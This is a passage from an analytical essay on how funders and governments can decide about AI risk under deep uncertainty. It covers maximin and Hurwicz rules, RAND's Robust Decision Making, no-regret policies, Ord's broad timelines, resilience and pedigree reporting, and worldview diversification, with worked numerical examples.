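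The critic of forecasting demanded measurable results, while its defender asked for patience with benefits that are hard to count, as advocates of work on institutions also do. A funder that insisted on measurable results would cut forecasting along with political work and spend more on bed nets. Coefficient Giving's grants for forecasting therefore show that it values numbers as an aid to decisions, but not that it prefers grants whose effects it can measure, and to some extent they suggest the opposite.

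### What a forecast misses when it leaves out voters

If funders do neglect politics, political events that affect AI might surprise them. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of data centres were concerned about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B. Most of this is unrelated to the risks that AI safety funders worry about, but forecasts of AI progress depend on the compute that data centres supply.

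It is hard to tell how far compute projections had allowed for such opposition. A projection that extends past growth reflects opposition only to the extent that it was already slowing construction. Epoch AI's growth model could account for a town's refusal only indirectly, for instance by making investment more expensive. The AI Futures Project's November forecast did not account for any deliberate slowdown, so readers have to judge for themselves how likely one is.

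An invented example shows how much local opposition could matter. Suppose a forecaster expects available compute to triple every year, but local opposition reduces this to a doubling. After three years, compute has grown 8-fold instead of 27-fold. It reaches the 27-fold increase after about 4.75 years, 21 months later than forecast.

The votes may have a far smaller effect. Companies can build in other towns or countries, and forecasts for 2027 depend mostly on data centres that already exist or are under construction. The votes could affect forecasts for the 2030s more, particularly if they encourage state or national restrictions.

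Months earlier, forecasters could have assigned probabilities to how many of the ballot measures would pass, then scored those forecasts on election night. Estimating how much compute each restriction would remove is harder, but no harder than estimating the date of AGI. A modeller who left out local politics could have included it, so the omission would be due less to the difficulty of measuring it than to the modeller's view of what matters.

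## Ways to decide without relying on a single number

A funder that distrusts every forecast about AI still has to choose between grants, and a government still has to decide whether to regulate AI. Critics of false precision, and some forecasters who share their worries, have proposed ways to decide without settling on one probability or date. Most of these methods introduce a number at a later step that is as poorly supported as the forecast it replaces.

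### Rules for a range of probabilities

Suppose a funder has $10 million and two proposals. An AI safety project would do 200 units of good if an AI catastrophe would otherwise happen, and none if it wouldn't. A public health project would do 10 units of good either way. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the safety project is worth 200p on average, so it is the better grant when p is above 5%. But the funder thinks the evidence supports only a range for p, from 1% to 20%, which is the kind of imprecise credence Elga argued against.

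| Expected good done by the grant | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety project | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Public health project | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best-known rule for such cases is maximin expected value. The funder finds each option's lowest expected value across the range and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Here the funder chooses public health, whose lowest value is 10, compared with 2 for the other option. The top of the range does not affect this choice, even if it is 90%.

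The funder could also apply the rule to the overall outcome for the world, not just to what its grant adds. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and the safety project would reduce that loss by 200.

| Expected outcome for the world | p = 1% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety project | −8 | −160 |
| Public health project | 0 | −190 |

Maximin now chooses the safety project, because −160 is better than −190. The grants and the range haven't changed, and a funder with a single credence would get the same answer from either table. The second table is probably the right one, since a cautious funder should worry more about catastrophes than about wasted grants. But with that table, only the top of the range affects the choice. Persuading the funder to extend the range past 5% settles the decision, even if the argument for the higher figure is weak and the evidence for lower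 ones is strong. Since estimates of AI risk differ by many powers of ten, the decision depends mostly on whose estimates the funder includes.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, make this objection in general terms. They compare a range of probabilities to a committee in which each member holds one of them, and complain that maximin takes account of only the most pessimistic member. In their example, two tax policies do about equally well under extreme assumptions, but one does much better under moderate ones. Maximin can still favour the other policy because it does slightly better at the extreme.

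Other rules have similar problems. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected values. In the first table, it favours the safety project if the weight on the worst value is below 79%, so the decision depends on an arbitrary weight instead of an uncertain probability. A more permissive rule allows any option that has the highest expected value at some probability in the range. It allows both grants, so it doesn't help a funder that can afford only one.

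### Testing plans against many futures

Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the American research organisation RAND, starts from plans rather than probabilities. Analysts and decision-makers agree on their goals, the possible plans, the main uncertainties and a computer model that connects these. They run each plan through the model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions to find the conditions in which it fails. Then they revise the plan to cope with those conditions and run the model again. They want a plan that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

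The method grew out of an argument at RAND about military simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the coming war. The modellers refused, saying their simulations provided insight, not predictions. Lempert later thought the sceptics should instead have asked whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to bring.

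An early study by Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They chose 1,611 sets of values, each representing a possible future, that reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000 but gave emissions for the middle of this century differing by up to a factor of ten. For each future they calculated each policy's regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best policy for that future. The combination generally had less regret than the tax alone, except where climate damage was small or clean technology spread easily without help.

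*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma 2025) applied the method to AI. It tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures, which differed in the speed of automation and how far tasks depend on one another, among other things. All of the best packages strongly encouraged improvements to already automated processes. Whether governments should also encourage the automation of new tasks depended mainly on how hard those tasks are to automate and how quickly automation would spread anyway. Policymakers can use this result without believing any particular growth forecast, and it gives them two quantities to watch.

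The study judges policies by income and inequality, so Kulveit's complaint about what modellers leave out applies to it too. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025) deals with one omission by calculating how large the benefits outside its model, such as safety, would have to be for society to keep AI as a tool and give up autonomous agents. To justify giving up the agents until 2045, those benefits would have to be worth, on average, 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. If a catastrophe would cost as much as 100 years of GDP, giving up the agents would have to lower its probability by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Nobody can say whether it would, but people can use this threshold to judge how accurate an estimate they need.

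A deeper problem is that probabilities can return when analysts count scenarios. Sytsma defines robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcomes across scenarios, but to turn a share of scenarios into a probability, someone has to decide how much weight each one gets. Suppose a plan fails if AI software becomes more than four times as efficient each year, and analysts consider everything from 1.5 to 10 times, the range of published estimates. The plan fails in 71% of scenarios if they are spaced evenly between 1.5 and 10, but in 48% if they are spaced by equal ratios, which is just as natural for a growth rate.

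Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply to the objection that counting possibilities amounts to giving each one a probability. If analysts count probability distributions instead of futures, and no single distribution is the correct one, then counting them doesn't give each one a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is. They think the objection is harder to answer when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

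They also object to using regret. A policy's regret depends on which other policies are available, so adding a new option can change which of the old ones looks best. They prefer a fixed standard, particularly for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if it had become unavoidable and every policy therefore had zero regret. They consider the method too new to have a track record on long-range policy that would show whether it leads to better decisions.

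Some exercises use a few scenarios instead of thousands of simulations. The British government's science office, GO-Science, combined six critical uncertainties in different ways to build the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*, so that officials could test policies against them. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, and predicts that many proposals will fail this test. Writing the scenario can expose a missing step, but a single scenario can't show how often a plan would fail. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes most existing AI scenarios as "much more illustrative than comprehensive".

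Someone must also decide which scenarios are plausible. In a discussion of *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a supporter of these methods accepted that the choice could be arbitrary, and pointed to research on selecting scenarios as a partial remedy. The approach's social benefits may be a more convincing argument for it, since people who will never agree on a probability can sometimes agree on a plan. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that the approach can repair "fractured conversations" among experts, decision-makers and the public.

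### Measures that pay off at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk of AI catastrophe is negligible. They would also make policymaking more responsive to new evidence. The appeal of their test is that it can make the probability irrelevant. A policy's expected net benefit is

ordinary benefits − cost + p × (extra benefit if a catastrophe is coming).

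If the ordinary benefits exceed the cost, the policy is worth having at every value of p, including zero. Otherwise it is worth having only when p is above a certain threshold. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Cost | Ordinary benefits | Extra benefit if a catastrophe is coming | Worth having if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better cybersecurity for hospitals | 5 | 8 | 100 | any value |
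| Ban on releasing AI models openly | 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 2% |

Officials can approve the cybersecurity programme without a forecast, but their decision on the ban depends on which forecast they accept, because the two medians from the 2022 tournament, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, fall on either side of its threshold. The proposal's main weakness is that the measures that pass its test easily, cheap ones with other benefits, cause little dispute. Expensive measures divide people most and seldom pass, so officials still have to judge whether the risk is high enough to justify them.

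Refusing such measures is also a decision, and it may turn out very badly if the risk is high. If p were 10%, refusing the ban would forgo a net benefit of 320 units. If restrictions increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the extra benefit in this formula would be negative, but the test can't show whether they have that effect.

The approach is more promising where the stakes are lower. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) applies it to jobs. It describes excited people who expect AI to create many jobs, alarmed people who think it could replace workers entirely, and patient people who expect technical limits and slow adoption. It suggests indicators to track and policies that would make sense under all three views. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine combinations of faster growth, job losses and greater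 inequality, and conclude that policies robust to different scenarios "would be especially valuable". Governments can usually revise a tax or training scheme that turns out to be wrong, so it doesn't have to suit every future from the start.

### Planning for a wide spread of dates

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that people should spread their forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI over a wide range of dates, rather than adopt short or long timelines. Ord's reason is that so many well-informed people disagree. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

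Even forecasters known for early dates have wide distributions. In the one Ord reproduces from Kokotajlo, for AI that matches top experts at almost every cognitive task, the most likely year was 2028, though the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval stretched from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord divides it by American presidential terms:

| When the AI arrives | Probability |
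|---|---|
| Current term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Someone who planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would be unprepared almost two times in three. Ord recommends dividing effort between preparing for early arrival and preparing for late arrival. He thinks governments and the wider world do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. If AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies and the government in Washington may be different, and public feeling about AI may be much stronger, so long-term plans shouldn't depend on the details of today's politics.

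Ord's main example is a book that takes about five years to be written, get published and have an effect. He thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He adds that AI safety work may do more good now, while fewer people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late.

The 80% figure depends on Ord's distribution. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, AI would be more likely than not to arrive within the five years, and the book would keep less than half its value. If the book would be worth 100 units if finished in time, and a quick project would be worth 50, Ord should write the book and someone with Kokotajlo's dates should do the quick project. If the book would be worth 300 units, both should write it unless they think the chance of AI coming first is above 83%. Broad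 timelines therefore make many decisions less sensitive to small changes in the forecast, but a close choice still depends on someone's judgment of the probabilities.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, argued in 2025 that most revisions to AI timelines shouldn't affect what anyone does. By her account, people abandon good projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster, worse ones, as if work counted only when finished before the median forecast date. She considers a plan that changes with every new AI model too fragile, and thinks people should look for one that works in many scenarios.

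This is good advice for anyone who treats a median as a deadline. One of Elmore's critics agreed that people plan too much around medians, but thought that narrower forecasts would still be very useful and that timeline models had helped draw officials' attention to AI. Elmore replied that dates cause panic and lead people to quibble about the forecast instead of facing the evidence behind it.

The case for Elmore's preferred policy, a pause, also depends on when dangerous AI might arrive and how large the danger is. A pause could help whether dangerous AI is two years away or ten, but it would delay the benefits of AI for longer if the danger is distant, and it would prevent little harm if the danger is small. Elmore thinks the risk already known is too high. That is a judgement about probability, and without a figure it is harder to compare with the judgement of someone who opposes a pause.

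### Reporting how firm a number is

Other proposals keep the number but add information about how much to rely on it. Gregory Lewis recommends giving a precise best guess along with its resilience, meaning how much the estimate would probably change with more evidence or thought. A forecaster might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan at 12%, and add that five more hours of work would probably shift this by about 6 percentage points. Lewis objects to rounding the 12% down to 10% to express doubt, because anyone who uses the rounded figure in a later calculation starts with an error of one sixth.

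A forecaster can predict how much further work would change her estimate, but not in which direction. If she expected the work to raise her estimate, she should raise it now. A funder could use the expected size of the change to decide what to study. If a grant is worthwhile only when the risk of famine is above 10%, an estimate of 12% justifies a few more hours of work if it could easily fall to 6%, but not if it would hardly change.

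The statement of resilience is itself an estimate, though people can sometimes check it. If Kokotajlo had called his date of late 2029 for an Automated Coder resilient, he would have turned out to be wrong within three months. A forecaster also has to say what kind of evidence she has in mind, because an hour's thought, a panel of superforecasters and the next five years of news could move an estimate by very different amounts. And listeners may forget the qualification. One reader of Lewis's proposal thought that a stranger in a pub who heard "12.4%" would take the speaker for an expert.

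An estimate can also be resilient when little evidence supports it. The 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction risk hardly changed, perhaps only because, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, almost no evidence bears on them.

In 1990, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation that adds a "pedigree" to each figure and its margin of error. The pedigree grades the figure's sources from 0 to 4 on several scales. For data, experiments score 4 and an educated guess scores 1. For agreement among colleagues, a field of competing schools scores 2. An estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI would presumably get a 1 and a 2 on these scales, and an insurer's estimate of car accidents would score much higher on both. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a related practice at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which rates its confidence in a finding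 on five levels from "very low" to "very high" and uses a separate scale for likelihood.

Grades would answer part of the complaint about methods, since readers could see from them that an estimate of 3% has no data behind it. But experts could disagree about the grades as much as about the number, and averaging the grades into a pedigree score of 1.7 would be false precision again. Readers might also ignore the grades, since the local officials whom Spohn and colleagues studied paid little attention to the quality of evidence. A funder would still have to decide what to do with a badly supported estimate when there is no better one.

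### Splitting a budget between worldviews

Open Philanthropy put substantial money behind every worldview it found highly plausible. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as helping the world's poor, improving the lives of farm animals or preventing global catastrophes. Karnofsky had considered calculating an expected value for each worldview instead, but thought most of the inputs would be "very poorly grounded".

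Part of his case is that returns diminish. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. The table applies this guess to a funder with ten plausible worldviews. One unit is the good that a tenth of the funder's budget would do under an ordinary worldview.

| How much better the best worldview is than the other nine | Good done by funding only the best | Good done by funding all ten equally |
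|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 2 | 10 |
| 5 times | 10 | 14 |
| 9 times | 18 | 18 |
| 20 times | 40 | 29 |

Spreading the money does more good as long as the best worldview is less than nine times better than the rest. Karnofsky accepts that it does less good if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, and his own example suggests that this can easily happen. He calculates that if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, campaigns against cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets. If hens don't matter, the campaigns do no good. Karnofsky still tended to think of the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable, but he found the uncertainty behind this hard to model formally, so his method relies on intuition about relative value instead of a calculation.

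His other main argument doesn't need the comparison. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will give some to the others' causes, up to the point where returns diminish. By Karnofsky's figures, the rich person's own cause would lose about half of what it could have achieved, while the others would achieve far more than they could have alone.

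A funder could divide an AI budget in the same way, with one share for people who fear that companies will soon lose control of AI and another for people who fear a slow decline of political institutions. Compute and institutions would then both get money without anyone estimating which danger is more likely. But the method doesn't determine how large each share should be. Karnofsky said the split need not be equal, and he gave no formula. The method also doesn't determine which worldviews are plausible enough to count, so a funder that had never taken politics seriously could diversify and still leave politics out.

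### The weights implied by a budget

Defenders of explicit numbers reply that, whichever of these methods a funder uses, a fixed budget forces trade-offs, so every allocation implies that some things matter more than others. A funder that won't write down its weights still has them, but nobody else can examine them. If it gives $60 million to work on compute and $40 million to work on institutions, it has compared the two, even if it says Knightian uncertainty rules out a comparison.

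The reply is right that refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the choice. But to infer the funder's weights from that choice, an outsider has to know how fast returns diminish, which is often as uncertain as the risk itself. Suppose the funder has divided the money to do the most good. The 60:40 split then implies that compute has 1.5 times the weight of institutions if the good done in each area grows with the logarithm of spending, but only about 1.2 times if it grows with the square root.

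Critics can add that the weights need not be probabilities. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing money into "buckets" for different worldviews according to the credence in each, the total value at stake, and possible "fairness agreements" between them. A large bucket may reflect a high credence, a low credence with enormous stakes, or a promise to treat another worldview fairly. The number of good applicants can also matter. A funder could publish its 60:40 split as a decision, explain the reasons and invite criticism without claiming to know the chance of an AI catastrophe.

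This answer doesn't justify a funder in assuming that publishing a range makes it honest about its ignorance. In the example of the two grants, the maximin choice depended on whether the top of the range was above 5%. If somebody chose a top of 20% because it sounded cautious, that choice would determine where $10 million went just as much as an invented single figure would, and people would be less likely to question it. The funder could instead publish the probability at which it would change its mind, 5%, and let people argue about whether the risk is above or below that. It would also have to publish its estimates of 200 and 10 units of good, because the 5% follows from them.
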